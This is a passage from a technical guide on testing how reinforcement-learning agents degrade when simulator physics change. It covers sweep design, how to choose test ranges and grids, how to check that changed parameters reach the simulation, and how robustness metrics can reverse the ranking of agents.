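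Training may not produce a policy that does this. Benad and colleagues compared memoryless agents with Amago, a method whose network carries information from step to step. Both trained on 20 settings, with ten seeds. In a task where the agent pushes a point mass to a goal, with varying mass and a motor that may be reversed, the memoryless agents scored 17 out of 100 on the training settings and Amago scored 66. On a cart-pole with varying pole length and a motor that may be reversed, memory barely helped: the memoryless agents scored 658 out of 1,000 and Amago scored 667. Benad and colleagues' own method, which learns to infer the setting by predicting the next state, reached 972, so the information was evidently available and Amago had not learned to use it well.

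Memory isn't always necessary for adaptation. Benjamins and colleagues note that the readings may encode the setting, in which case the conflict doesn't arise for a memoryless policy. For example, a legged robot might sag under a heavier load, which would change its joint angles.

An adaptive policy can pass a sweep with frozen weights, so returns alone don't show whether a policy is tolerant or adaptive. The distinction matters in practice because an adaptive policy needs time to identify the setting. With a reversed motor on the cart-pole, the policy has perhaps ten steps to do so before the pole is lost.

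### Interpolation and extrapolation

Whether a test setting is new to an agent depends on the training distribution, meaning which settings were used in training and how often. Testing at new settings inside the training range is interpolation, and testing outside it is extrapolation. A test that changes several parameters can do both at once, as Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) point out in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a cart's mass may be inside its training range while the length of the pole it balances is outside. Some combinations of values within the ranges may also be missing from training. If heavy carts always had long poles in training, a heavy cart with a short pole is a new combination, even though both values are familiar.

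Benad and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. With scores on all tasks scaled to run from 0 to 1, their memoryless agents averaged 0.56 on the training settings, 0.56 on new settings inside the training range and 0.43 outside it. Amago averaged 0.79, 0.79 and 0.61. Some of the drop may occur because the outer settings are harder for any agent. In one task, for instance, they include much stronger gravity. The lack of any drop inside the range suggests that 20 training settings were enough to cover it.

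The same grid of parameter values can test interpolation or extrapolation, depending on which values the agent trained on. Ghosh and colleagues test eight pole lengths, including the standard one. If an agent trained only at the standard length, the other seven test extrapolation. If it trained on lengths drawn from the whole range, all eight test interpolation or lie at the ends of the training range.

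### What a method gets to see in training

Domain randomisation trains an agent on a range of settings by drawing a new one at random for each episode. The user has to choose the range, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes as a way to encode knowledge about how the test is likely to differ from training. For example, someone who suspects that friction is hard to measure trains the agent with a wide range of friction values. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the policy should perform in the target environment if the range covers that environment's true parameters. Domain randomisation is therefore meant to produce good results on a grid inside the range, and such results are little evidence of how the agent handles changes that nobody anticipated.

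Other methods use an uncertainty set, the range of settings over which they take the worst case, and some policies receive the true setting as an input even during the test. Each arrangement makes the same sweep answer a different question:

| Information the method receives | Question the sweep answers |
|---|---|
| Nominal setting only | How much tolerance does ordinary training leave? |
| Nominal setting and an uncertainty set | Does preparing for the worst case in that set help? |
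| Episodes drawn from the test range | Can one policy cover the range after training on it? |
| Episodes from the range, and the true ξ as an input | How well can a policy do when it knows the setting? |

Gu and colleagues make a related distinction between post-training tests, in which the disruptor acts only during testing, and in-training tests, in which it acts during both training and testing. Their experiments with changed physics used in-training tests, so those agents had already encountered the disturbance before testing.

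If a ranking mixes rows of the table, an algorithm can rank higher because of extra information rather than a better method. For example, a designer of the simple controller who knows only the 1 kg cart might choose k₁ = 15, which fails at 1.43 kg. Another designer, who knows that the cart may weigh up to 2 kg, can use the same formula but choose k₁ = 25, which keeps the pole upright for carts up to about 2.45 kg.

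## Choosing the parameters, the ranges and the test points

### Which parameters to vary

A tester can rarely vary every constant in a simulator. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) presents a suite of robustness tests that runs on MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. One of its robots, Ant, has four legs and 13 masses that a user can change. The standard tests vary at most three of these, the masses of the torso and one part of each front leg, so an agent could pass every test and still fall over with a heavier hind leg.

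Good parameters to vary are constants that the tester doesn't know exactly on the real machine, or that change in use, such as a payload. They should also affect the motion in different ways, unlike the cart-pole's cart mass and push strength. A constant that hardly affects the motion, such as the pole's mass, is a poor choice. Nearly any agent will produce a flat curve for it, and counting that curve as evidence makes the agent look robust to more changes than it is.

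### How the range shapes the result

In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary TD3 agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, at the default friction of 1.0. The agents' return at that setting was about 3,010. Over ten friction values from 0.1 to 2.0, each agent's lowest return averaged 2,840, which is 6% below their return at the default friction. When the range extended to 3.0, the lowest return averaged 400, which is 87% below. Whether ordinary training looks robust therefore depends on the upper limit of the tested range.

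The most convincing way to set a range is to measure how much the real system varies. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for traffic lights, with a test set of 345 real intersections in Salt Lake City. It describes each by its lanes, speed limits, turning lanes and traffic, using data from street maps and the state's transport department. For a robot, the ranges would come from the manufacturer's tolerances and the loads the robot will carry. If return drops by 20% within such a range, a similar drop could occur when the robot is in use.

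Other researchers pick values at which agents start to fail. Packer and colleagues tested each task in a default version, a "random" version with moderate changes, and an "extreme" version. They chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), Glossop, Panerati and colleagues injected noise and outside forces instead of changing masses or lengths. They varied each disturbance from levels at which all or most agents succeeded to levels at which every agent failed.

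With ranges like these, the drop in performance is partly a result of how the range was chosen. If a tester keeps adding weight to the cart until the pole falls, the curve is bound to end in failure, so that failure is not a finding. Where the drop begins can still be informative, and so can the order in which agents fail. If one agent drops the pole at 1.5 kg and another at 3 kg, the tester's decision to continue to 5 kg didn't cause that difference. The comparison is less fair if the tester set the range by watching only one of the agents, because only that agent is then certain to fail within it.

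Rankings can also depend on the range. Tanabe and colleagues compared domain randomisation with M2TD3, their version of TD3 that trains for the worst setting in an uncertainty set. They tested each method on the range it was trained on. On Hopper with friction up to 2.0, domain randomisation scored higher in the worst case, 3,420 against 2,880. With friction up to 3.0, M2TD3 was slightly ahead, 621 against 528, though the margin was smaller than the error. A claim that one method is more robust than another therefore needs to include the range.

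### A test range without the nominal setting

RRLS tests Hopper with torso masses from 0.1 to 3.0, a range that excludes 3.53, the reference value at which the ordinary agent trains. Both the range and the reference value come from Tanabe and colleagues, who note that the original value is missing from the range in two of their tasks, Hopper with two varied parameters and Hopper with three. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues repeat the range and the reference value without that note.

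Every torso in the test is thus lighter than the one the agent trained with, by between 15% and 97%. The results don't measure how the agent copes with extra weight, such as a robot's payload. The range also puts the ordinary agent at a disadvantage, because it has to extrapolate at every test point, while an agent trained by domain randomisation on the test range only has to interpolate. RRLS uses the ordinary agent's return as the zero of its scoring scale, so this disadvantage affects the scores of all the other methods.

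It is hard to tell how much the missing nominal setting matters. Tanabe and colleagues' ordinary agents lost 36% of their average return on Hopper when the test varied torso mass as well as friction. On Walker, a two-legged robot with the same reference torso mass but a range of 0.1 to 5.0, the agents lost only 13%. We would expect this difference if the range caused the larger loss on Hopper, but the two robots also differ in other ways.

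Anyone using the suite should print the ranges from the installed code before running a test, because published tables can differ. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the RRLS table gives a friction range of 0.1 to 3.0 for the test with one parameter. Tanabe and colleagues give 0.1 to 4.0 for the test with the same name and use 3.0 as the upper limit in a separate, easier test. The RRLS README shows how to build a custom test set with different bounds. For Hopper, a torso range centred on 3.53 would let a tester measure losses both above and below that value.

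### Where to place the test values

Tanabe and colleagues use ten evenly spaced values for each parameter. Ant's torso has a default mass of 0.33 and a range of 0.1 to 3.0, so even spacing puts one value below the default and nine above it. If each value were instead a fixed multiple of the one before, four would lie below the default and six above. Multiples usually suit masses and lengths better, because halving a mass is about as large a physical change as doubling it. The spacing also affects any average over the grid. With even spacing, Ant's average return mostly measures performance with a torso heavier than the default.

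Neither arrangement includes 0.33 as a test value. A tester should add the nominal setting to the grid so that the same procedure measures the return before and after the change.

Extra test values are most useful near a sharp drop. Suppose an agent scores 500 with a 1 kg cart and 80 with a 2 kg cart. Testing it at 1.5 kg shows which half of the interval contains the drop, and halving four more times narrows the interval to about 0.03 kg. Ten evenly spaced values would only narrow it to about 0.1 kg. Halving works reliably only if the return drops once and stays low.

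### One parameter at a time

The sweep that takes the least compute varies one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their nominal values. Each curve is easy to read and shows which parameter caused a drop in performance, but the sweep can't show whether two changes that are harmless separately are harmful together.

The simple cart-pole controller with k₁ = 15 demonstrates the problem. It keeps the pole up as long as the total mass times gravity stays below 15. At normal gravity it can handle any cart from 1 to 1.4 kg, and with the normal cart it can handle gravity from 9.8 to 13.6 m/s². If a tester varied each parameter alone on an endless track, both performance curves would be flat. But with a 1.25 kg cart and gravity of 12.25 m/s², each well inside its range, a pole that starts 0.05 radians from vertical tilts past 12° after about 170 steps. On a grid of ten masses by ten gravities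 over the same two ranges, the controller can't hold the pole up at 52 of the 100 settings.

Testing a few chosen combinations is a compromise. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated robot hands, first applies disturbances such as changed gravity or a shifted hand position separately, then combines more and more of them. Five disturbances that are either on or off have 32 combinations, but adding them one by one requires only five tests. The order then matters, however. If the return collapses when the fourth disturbance is added to the first three, the tester doesn't know whether the fourth would have had the same effect alone or only in combination with one of the others.

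### Full grids and their cost

A full grid tests every combination of the chosen values. It reveals interactions, and it also produces a map of the return surface that other researchers can reuse. Its cost grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values of three parameters make 1,000 settings. With 5 episodes at each setting and 10 seeds, which is what Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues use, that comes to

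10 × 10 × 10 × 5 × 10 = 50,000 episodes

for each method. A fourth parameter would raise the number to 500,000. Episodes in these tasks last up to 1,000 steps, so the test can take 50 million steps, as many as the training of all ten agents. Tanabe and colleagues ran 30 episodes per setting, which makes 300,000 episodes and up to six times as many steps as the training. A test step is cheaper than a training step, because the network doesn't learn from it, but a tester still has to plan for this.

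Extra episodes average the results over starting states, while extra seeds average them over training runs. If the simulator and the policy are deterministic after the start, repeating an episode from the same state gives exactly the same return, so extra episodes help only if they start from different states. Glossop and colleagues used a single starting state in all their tests to treat the agents equally. In a sweep over masses, a tester can be equally fair by using the same list of starting states for every agent at every setting.

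### Corners, random draws and searches

Packer and colleagues' extreme version samples only the corners of the parameter space. Every parameter must lie in one of two intervals, one below its moderate range and one above it, so with three parameters there are eight corner boxes. This concentrates the tests on settings where several parameters change at once, which are often the hardest. The simple controller, for example, does worst in the corner with a heavy cart and strong gravity.

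Corners can also be mild, because some changes cancel. In Packer and colleagues' cart-pole, one corner box starts at a push of 15 N and a pole half-length of 0.75 m, where a push turns the pole about as hard as it does by default. Testing only the moderate box and the corners also leaves out most of the space. For HalfCheetah, the moderate range covers half of the full range of each of the three parameters, so the moderate box makes up an eighth of the space and the eight corner boxes together make up another eighth. No test covers the remaining three quarters, which includes, for example, a robot with very low friction but normal power and weight.

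Within each version, Packer and colleagues draw a new random setting for each of 1,000 test episodes. Unlike a grid, random draws let the tester choose any number of settings, however many parameters there are. And if only one parameter matters, 100 random draws cover 100 different values of it, whereas a grid of 1,000 settings covers only ten. But random draws can miss a small region where the agent fails. If it fails in 2% of the space, 100 random settings have a 13% chance of missing that region entirely. One episode per setting gives a good average over the range but only a rough idea of the return at any particular point.

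A tester who only wants to know the worst-case return can search for the setting that produces it, using earlier results to decide where to test next. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, build such a search into training. They find the setting where the current policy earns the least, train an agent for that setting, combine what it has learned with the earlier results, and repeat. They describe finding the worst setting accurately as a bottleneck, because the return surface can have several separate low points. For example, if a cart-pole policy fails with both very short and very long poles, a search that starts at the default length and always moves towards lower returns will find only one of these failures.

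M2TD3 reduces this risk by tracking several candidates for the worst setting and replacing any that come too close together or are rarely the worst. On Inverted Pendulum, with the pole's mass varied, agents trained with one candidate had an average worst-case return of 577 out of 1,000, compared with 822 for five candidates and 907 for ten. For the final test, however, Tanabe and colleagues took the lowest return on a plain grid, and an agent may do worse between the grid points.

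The table compares the designs for three parameters, with 5 episodes per setting and 10 seeds. The 100 random settings are an arbitrary choice.

| Design | Settings | Episodes per method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time, ten values each | 30 | 1,500 | Harmful combinations |
| Full grid, ten values each | 1,000 | 50,000 | Failures between grid points |
| The eight corner points | 8 | 400 | Failures anywhere else |
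| Random draws | 100 | 5,000 | Small regions of failure |
| Search for the worst setting | Varies | Varies | Other low points, and the average |

A sensible plan for a new task is to start with single-parameter curves, drop the parameters that have no effect even in combination with a few others, and use the remaining episodes for a grid over two or three of the rest. A final search may then find failures that the grid missed.

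### Checking that the change reaches the physics

The test is useless if the simulator ignores the new values. In Gymnasium's cart-pole, changing the cart mass has no effect unless the tester also updates the stored total mass. Without that update, the returns stay the same across the sweep. The tester can't detect the mistake from the returns alone, because a robust agent would also score 500 at every mass.

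One push is enough to catch it. The tester sets all four state variables to zero, so that the cart is at rest in the middle with the pole upright, pushes right once, and reads the two velocities. The equations of motion predict the following values, with the pole's angular velocity first, in radians per second, and the cart's velocity second, in metres per second:

| Constant changed | Correct values | Values if the stored numbers are out of date |
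|---|---|---|
| None | −0.293 and 0.195 | – |
| Cart mass to 2 kg | −0.148 and 0.099 | −0.293 and 0.195 |
| Pole mass to 0.2 kg | −0.286 and 0.190 | −0.316 and 0.196 |
| Half-length to 1 m | −0.146 and 0.195 | −0.146 and 0.188 |

The three mistakes have different effects. With the cart's mass, nothing changes. With the pole's mass, the push appears to get stronger when it should get weaker. With the length, the pole responds correctly and only the cart's velocity is wrong, by about 3%, so a tester who looked only at the pole would miss the error.

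The same check catches two other mistakes. The first is assigning a value to the wrong layer of the task. Gymnasium normally wraps the task in several layers of helper code, and a value assigned to the outer layer doesn't reach the simulation, so the tester has to assign it to the task's "unwrapped" form. The second is changing constants in a program that the test doesn't run. The Farama Foundation's documentation shows two ways to run many cart-poles at once, and one of them uses a separate program written for speed, where constants changed in the ordinary program have no effect.

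It is safer to use a task that recalculates everything itself. The cart-pole in MTEnv, a library of tasks with adjustable physics, does this in the function that sets its constants. The version from aai-institute takes the masses and the length when it creates the task, so a tester can create a new task for each setting. In simulators without a simple formula, a tester can run the same list of actions from the same start at two settings and compare the readings. Identical readings mean the change had no effect, but different readings don't prove that the simulator applied it correctly.

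### Reporting a family of tasks

*The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues for testing at more than one parameter setting, even when the goal is only to rank algorithms. A task like "balance a pole on a cart" doesn't specify the masses, the length or the gravity, so the usual default is an arbitrary choice among many possible versions of the task. The paper uses 576 versions, covering every combination of four pole lengths, four cart masses, four pole masses, three push strengths and three gravities. Its scores appear to come from agents trained from scratch at each setting, as in Eshwar and colleagues' experiment, so they reflect the performance of algorithms more than that of frozen policies. But the argument for testing many settings applies to both.

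On the default cart-pole, all four algorithms earned a perfect score. Across the family of cart-pole settings, PPO came first, solving 61% optimally. TRPO, its predecessor, was second with 56%, followed by DQN and ARS, which improves a policy by trying random changes to its weights. On Pendulum, TRPO looked best at the default, but SAC was best across 180 settings. On HalfCheetah, PPO beat TD3 at the default but fell behind it across 120 settings.

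Combining extreme values automatically can also create settings that no agent could solve. These account for some of the nearly 17% of cart-pole settings in which all four algorithms struggled. In 64 of the family's 576 settings, the push is only 1 N, the cart weighs 6 or 10 kg, and gravity is normal or doubled. A motionless pole that leans more than 1° on such a cart will fall whatever the agent does, and the starting lean can be almost 3°. At the other extreme, a push of 100 N on a 0.1 kg cart with a very short pole knocks the pole over within two steps. For its smaller families of five settings each, the paper reports a check that every setting is solvable. Large grids need the same check, or at least a specialist agent trained at the settings where all the algorithms fail. The cart-pole family also leaves out the standard cart-pole, which has a push of 10 N, because its three push strengths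 are 1, 50 and 100 N.

Testing hundreds of settings takes a lot of computation if each one requires a new training run, so the paper compares ways to choose a smaller number. Drawing settings at random, with repeats allowed, gave estimates that varied a lot from one sample to the next. Grouping similar settings and testing one from each group, with each result weighted by the group's size, was more consistent, and the paper recommends it in general. However, it may not reduce the testing by much, because in the traffic-light experiments grouping was reliable only when the tester could run at least half of the settings.

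An average over a family also depends on each member's weight. The cart-pole ranking gives all 576 settings equal weight, so a cart-pole with almost no gravity counts as much as one with normal gravity. The paper points out that traffic engineers in New York and Salt Lake City might need different weights, and that the weights can change which algorithm comes first. If a tester publishes the return at every setting along with the average, engineers in each city can calculate their own ranking from the same test.

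## Turning a grid of returns into a measure of degradation

A sweep over three parameters can produce a thousand returns for each agent, too many to compare by eye. Researchers therefore reduce them to one or a few numbers, but don't agree on which. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) called the lack of a standard metric "a severe problem". Depending on the metric, the same returns can make either of two agents look more robust.

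### Two agents at five pole lengths

Suppose a tester runs two invented cart-pole agents, both trained at the default pole length, and gets these average returns:

| Pole length, as a multiple of the default | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 60 |
| Agent B | 380 | 400 | 390 | 370 | 330 |

Agent A's returns are perfect up to 1.5 times the default length but collapse at 2.5 times. Agent B's returns are mediocre at every length. The next table shows the common measures for both agents. J(ξ) is short for J(π, ξ), ξ₀ is the nominal setting, and ξ₁ to ξₙ are the n grid settings, including the nominal one.

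| Measure | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from nominal, at the longest pole | J(ξ₀) − J(ξ) | 440 | 70 |
| Share of nominal return kept, at the longest pole | J(ξ) / J(ξ₀) | 12% | 82.5% |
| Average over the grid | (J(ξ₁) + … + J(ξₙ)) / n | 392 | 374 |
| Worst setting | lowest J(ξᵢ) | 60 | 330 |
| Mean of the worst 40% of settings | mean of the 0.4n lowest J(ξᵢ) | 230 | 350 |
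| Geometric mean | (J(ξ₁) × … × J(ξₙ))^(1/n) | 313 | 373 |
| Success rate | episodes that reach the goal / all episodes | needs the single episodes | needs the single episodes |
| Width of the range with a return of at least 300 | longest such length − shortest | 1.65 | at least 2 |

A does better at the default length and on the average, but B does better on the worst setting, the worst 40%, the geometric mean and the width, and loses less return. If the tester had stopped at 1.5 times the default length, A would have done better on every measure, except that the two would have tied on the width for thresholds of 380 or less.

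Such reversals also happen with real agents. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of tests for robot policies, FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of episodes under normal conditions and π0.5 in 93.3%. When conditions such as the camera's position changed during the task, FastWAM's success rate fell to 70.1% and π0.5's to 73.8%.

### Loss from nominal and share of return kept

The loss is the number of points by which an agent's return falls when the physics changes. The share kept is the proportion of the original return that remains, which makes it easier to compare tasks with different reward scales.

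Both suit questions about a single agent, such as which parameter it is most sensitive to. In *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust training methods and tests, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report results for a policy that controls two robot arms from camera images. At the largest changes tested, the policy kept 95% of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 33% with blurred images. Both percentages are relative to the same nominal performance, so they rank the disturbances fairly, at least for the sizes of change tested.

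Losses are less suitable for choosing between agents. A loses an average of 108 points over the five lengths and B only 26, yet A has the higher average return. An engineer who doesn't know the length of her pole should care about the return she will get, not how far it lies below the return at some other length.

### What an average assumes

An average over the grid estimates the return at a setting drawn at random from those tested. It therefore presupposes a probability for each setting. Written out in full, it is

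w₁J(ξ₁) + w₂J(ξ₂) + … + wₙJ(ξₙ),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are those probabilities and add up to 1. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same point about training: maximising mean performance over many versions of the physics "assumes a known distribution over model parameters". A tester who takes a plain average has chosen a distribution too, because each setting then has a weight of 1/n.

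In the example, each length has a weight of 20%. If the longest pole had probability p and the other four lengths shared the rest equally, A's lead over B would be 90 − 360p points. A therefore scores higher when p is below 0.25, and B when it is above. The value of p depends on the poles the agent will meet and can't be worked out from the returns.

Zhang and colleagues' own measure, Robust-AUC, is an average of this kind. They plot the return against one parameter v and divide the area under the curve by the width of the range:

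Robust-AUC = area under the curve / (v_max − v_min).

For the two invented agents, joining the points with straight lines gives 420 for A and 379 for B. This gap is wider than the one between the plain averages because the lengths at the two ends count half as much as the others, and A's collapse is at one end.

The spacing of the test values can skew the average far more than it did for Ant's torso mass. In Zhang and colleagues' cart-pole, they sample 20 values uniformly for the damping of the pole's hinge, from the nominal 0.000002 up to 0.2. About nine in ten of those values are above 0.02, which is 10,000 times the nominal damping, so the score mostly reflects performance at extremely high damping. If each value were instead a fixed multiple of the one before, only about a fifth would be above 0.02.

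For some of their random tests, Chen and colleagues avoid this by drawing multipliers log-uniformly, which makes equal ratios equally likely.

Averaging over several tasks also requires choosing weights. Of the 110 changed settings on which Chen and colleagues test agents that learn by interacting with a simulator, 72 belong to three of the six tasks, which use the legged robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. Pooling all the settings would give these three tasks 65% of the weight. Chen and colleagues instead average within each task and then weight the six tasks equally, which reduces that share to half.

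### Measures of the low returns

The worst-case measure is the agent's lowest expected return at any setting on the grid. It requires no probabilities, which helps when nobody knows how often each setting will occur and a failure would be serious. But the result depends on a single setting, however unlikely it is, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to fall below the true minimum.

*Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) makes the worst case more informative by calculating it separately at each distance from nominal. The grid varies two parameters, such as body mass and surface friction, with the nominal setting at its centre. The distance ρ is the number of grid steps to a setting, counted along whichever parameter has changed more. The measure is then

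ρ-robustness = lowest J(ξ) among the settings at distance ρ.

For the five pole lengths, A scores 500, 400 and 60 at distances of one, two and three steps, while B scores 380, 370 and 330. The ranking changes between two and three steps, which a single minimum would not show. The scores also depend on the size of the steps, since one step of mass counts as much as one step of friction.

The mean of the worst fraction is a compromise between the average and the minimum. Statisticians call it the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

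CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ q_α ],

where q_α is the α-quantile, the value that a fraction α of the results do not exceed. As *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains, setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and moving it towards 0 approaches the worst case. In the example, B leads for the worst 20%, 40% and 60% of lengths. It still leads for the worst 80%, by 367.5 to 365. Only the full average puts A ahead. Unlike the minimum, CVaR does need probabilities, because without them there is no way to determine which settings make up the worst 40%.

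The mean of the worst fraction of returns can be taken over settings or over episodes, and the results can differ widely. Packer and colleagues describe a training method, EPOpt, that maximises the mean return over the worst fraction of environments. Chan and colleagues apply conditional value at risk (CVaR) to repeated episodes of one fixed policy. Suppose a policy lasts 500 steps in three quarters of its episodes and 100 steps in the rest, at every pole length. It averages 400 steps at each length, so the mean over its worst quarter of settings is 400, while the mean over its worst quarter of episodes is 100.

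Zhang and colleagues combine both levels. At each parameter value they run 100 episodes, 20 for each of five separately trained policies, and plot the 10% quantile of the returns instead of the average. If one policy fails in every episode at some value, at least a fifth of the episodes there are failures, so the 10% quantile is a failing return. Robust-AUC therefore averages over parameter values but uses a pessimistic measure over episodes and training runs.

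The geometric mean also gives low returns more influence, without excluding the high ones. It reflects proportional changes, so halving the return at one of five settings lowers it by 13%, whether the return drops from 500 to 250 or from 60 to 30. Packer and colleagues use it to combine success rates from three test conditions outside the training distribution. If the success rates were 90%, 90% and 10%, the ordinary average would be 63% and the geometric mean 43%. A single rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

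The geometric mean works well for success rates, which have a natural zero, but less well for returns. It may not exist when returns are negative, as they are in many tasks, and adding a constant to make them positive can change the ranking. If every return in the example were 1,000 points higher, A would have the higher geometric mean (1,380 to 1,374), although neither agent's behavior would have changed. The share of nominal return has the same weakness.

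### Success rates and widths

A success rate measures how often the agent does what its user needs. For cart-pole, Packer and colleagues use the older version's threshold of 195 steps, and they count a Hopper or HalfCheetah episode as a success if the robot walks 20 metres. The rate has the same meaning in every task, but it ignores near misses, so a robot that falls after 19 metres counts the same as one that falls after two.

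A tester can't recover the success rate from average returns. An average of 400 on the current version of cart-pole could come from a policy that lasts 400 steps in every episode, which has a success rate of zero under the usual threshold of 475. It could also come from a policy that lasts 500 steps in three quarters of its episodes and 100 in the rest, which has a success rate of 75%. The tester therefore has to save the result of every episode.

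The width of the range above a threshold measures how far a parameter can change before performance becomes unacceptable. It is in the parameter's own units, so an engineer can compare it with a manufacturer's tolerance. An endpoint that falls between grid points has to be interpolated. With linear interpolation between the last two lengths, A's return drops to 300 at 2.15 times the default length, so its range runs from 0.5 to 2.15. B stays above 300 across the whole grid, so its width is at least 2, but its true limit lies outside the grid.

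Which agent has the wider range can depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 450, A's range has a width of 1.25, while B has no range because its return is below 450 even at the nominal length. A sensible check is to repeat the calculation with other thresholds. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) does this for a related measure, how much a policy's weights, rather than the physics, can change before the policy fails. Evolution strategies, a method that improves policies through random changes to their weights, produced the widest range under every definition tried.

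Reporting a width also assumes that the good settings form one unbroken interval. If an agent fails at 1.5 times the default length but succeeds at 1 and 2 times, the tester should report the gap instead of the distance between the outer limits.

### Returns at the cap

All these measures are calculated from the return, and a capped return can hide a loss of safety margin. The simple controller with k₁ = 15, tested on an endless track, scores 500 with both a 1 kg cart and a 1.4 kg cart, so its measured degradation is zero. But the margin by which k₁ exceeds the required Mg falls from 4.2 with the lighter cart to 0.3 with the heavier one, a loss of more than nine tenths.

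When returns are capped, ranking agents by return can let negligible differences affect the result. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on a cart-pole balancing task with a maximum return of 1,000 and ranked them separately for each of four parameters. Their own method had the best average rank, 2.5. When they varied the damping of the cart's slide along its rail, all six methods scored between 999.3 and 999.6, and the differences were smaller than the stated uncertainty of any single score. Their method ranked first on this parameter, which counted as much toward the average as a first place on any other. Without this parameter, its average rank is 3.0, behind two methods tied at 2.67.

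The opposite problem occurs when every method scores near the bottom. *GEM* (2026) scaled the masses of simulated robots and found that all methods, including a simple reference method, dropped to almost zero on the AntMaze task. The paper treats that test as uninformative. When two agents both score near zero, their scores don't show which came closer to succeeding.

Longer episodes can reveal some failures that the cap hides. A tester can also use a graded score. Glossop and colleagues score each cart-pole step as

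exp(−cost),

where the cost grows with the squared distance of the cart and pole from their goal and with the squared force. A pole that sways widely therefore scores less than one that stands still, even if neither falls. However, they divide the total by the number of steps the episode actually lasted, so an early fall isn't penalised for the missing steps. An episode that ends after 50 of 250 steps with an average of 0.6 per step scores 0.6. Dividing by the full 250 steps would give 0.12.

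### Rewards that depend on the parameter

The return can change even if the agent does its job as well as before, because the reward may depend on the parameter under test. Packer and colleagues give the example of HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the reward combines progress with penalties, such as one for electricity use. A slightly heavier torso changes the energy the robot uses and therefore its reward, even if the robot still walks the same 20 metres.

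Suppose a robot earns 2 points per step for progress and loses 0.5 for energy use. With a heavier torso, it walks just as fast but loses 0.7. Its return drops by 13%, although there may be no policy that moves the heavier body with less energy. Whether this counts as degradation depends on the purpose of the test. The drop matters to someone who pays for the electricity, but it doesn't show that the robot walks badly. Recording distance, energy and falls separately lets the tester distinguish higher energy use from worse walking. The standard cart-pole task avoids this problem because its reward per step is fixed.

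### Poor agents that keep a large share

Measuring degradation as a share of nominal return makes an agent that was poor at the nominal setting look more robust, because it has less return to lose. Agent B keeps 93.5% of its nominal return on average over the grid, and A keeps 78.4%. Dividing their average returns by the maximum of 500 instead gives 74.8% for B and 78.4% for A. B scores almost 19 percentage points higher on the first measure only because the denominator is its own nominal return.

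*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) measures robustness by the percentage loss in score. Under mild changes to how the robot can move, its method's score fell from 67.4 to 54.4, a loss of 19.3%, while two competing methods lost more than half. The percentages are easier to interpret alongside the scores, because a method that fell from 20 to 17 would have lost only 15% but still scored far lower.

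For this reason, *ARB4WM* (2026), which tests agents against deliberate attacks rather than changed physics, divides the area under each return curve by a fixed number. For one group of tasks, that number is 1,000, regardless of the agent's return without an attack. With a fixed divisor, the nominal return belongs in a separate column, where a low value is easy to see.

### Scores relative to other algorithms

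A fixed maximum isn't always available, because running robots have no obvious perfect score. In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues therefore measure each method against two others:

score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|.

Here v is the method's average or worst return over the grid. Ordinary TD3 always scores 0. M2TD3, which trains for the worst setting, scores 1 if it beats TD3 and −1 if it doesn't. Because of the absolute value, a higher return always gives a higher score.

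The score becomes unstable when the two reference returns are close, because it divides by the difference between them. On HumanoidStandup, where a simulated human body must stand up from the floor, TD3's worst-case return averaged 64,577 and M2TD3's 71,901. The gap is 7,324, but the standard deviations across ten seeds were 16,607 and 24,317, so the standard error of the gap is about 9,300, larger than the gap itself. Zouitine and colleagues note that the high variance prevents firm conclusions in many of the tasks.

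The size of the reference gap affects the scores of NR-MDP, a method that trains the agent against an opponent who interferes with its actions. On HumanoidStandup, NR-MDP's worst-case return was 25% below TD3's and its score was −2.22. On Walker, its return was 86% below TD3's, but its score was only −0.05 because the reference gap was large compared with both returns. NR-MDP's average score over the five robots is −0.58, but without HumanoidStandup it is −0.18. If a repeat of the HumanoidStandup experiment had put M2TD3 only 1,000 points above the same TD3 result, NR-MDP would have scored −16 with the same return.

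Chen and colleagues use fixed reference returns for each task instead:

score = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

For Hopper, R_min is −20, the return of a random policy, and R_max is 3,234, the return of an expert policy, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. Because both references come from published data, retraining one method doesn't change the scores of the others. The same references apply to every setting, so a score of 50 with a heavier torso doesn't mean that the agent achieved half of what was possible there. Estimating what was possible would require at least a specialist trained at that setting.

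## Telling real degradation from chance and from tuning

Every return on a grid is an estimate from a limited number of training runs and episodes. If an agent averages 480 at the default pole length and 450 at double that length, the longer pole may have caused the drop, or the drop may disappear in a repeat of the experiment. A method can also look robust because its designers tuned it until it did well on the settings they report.

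### Seeds, starting states and episodes

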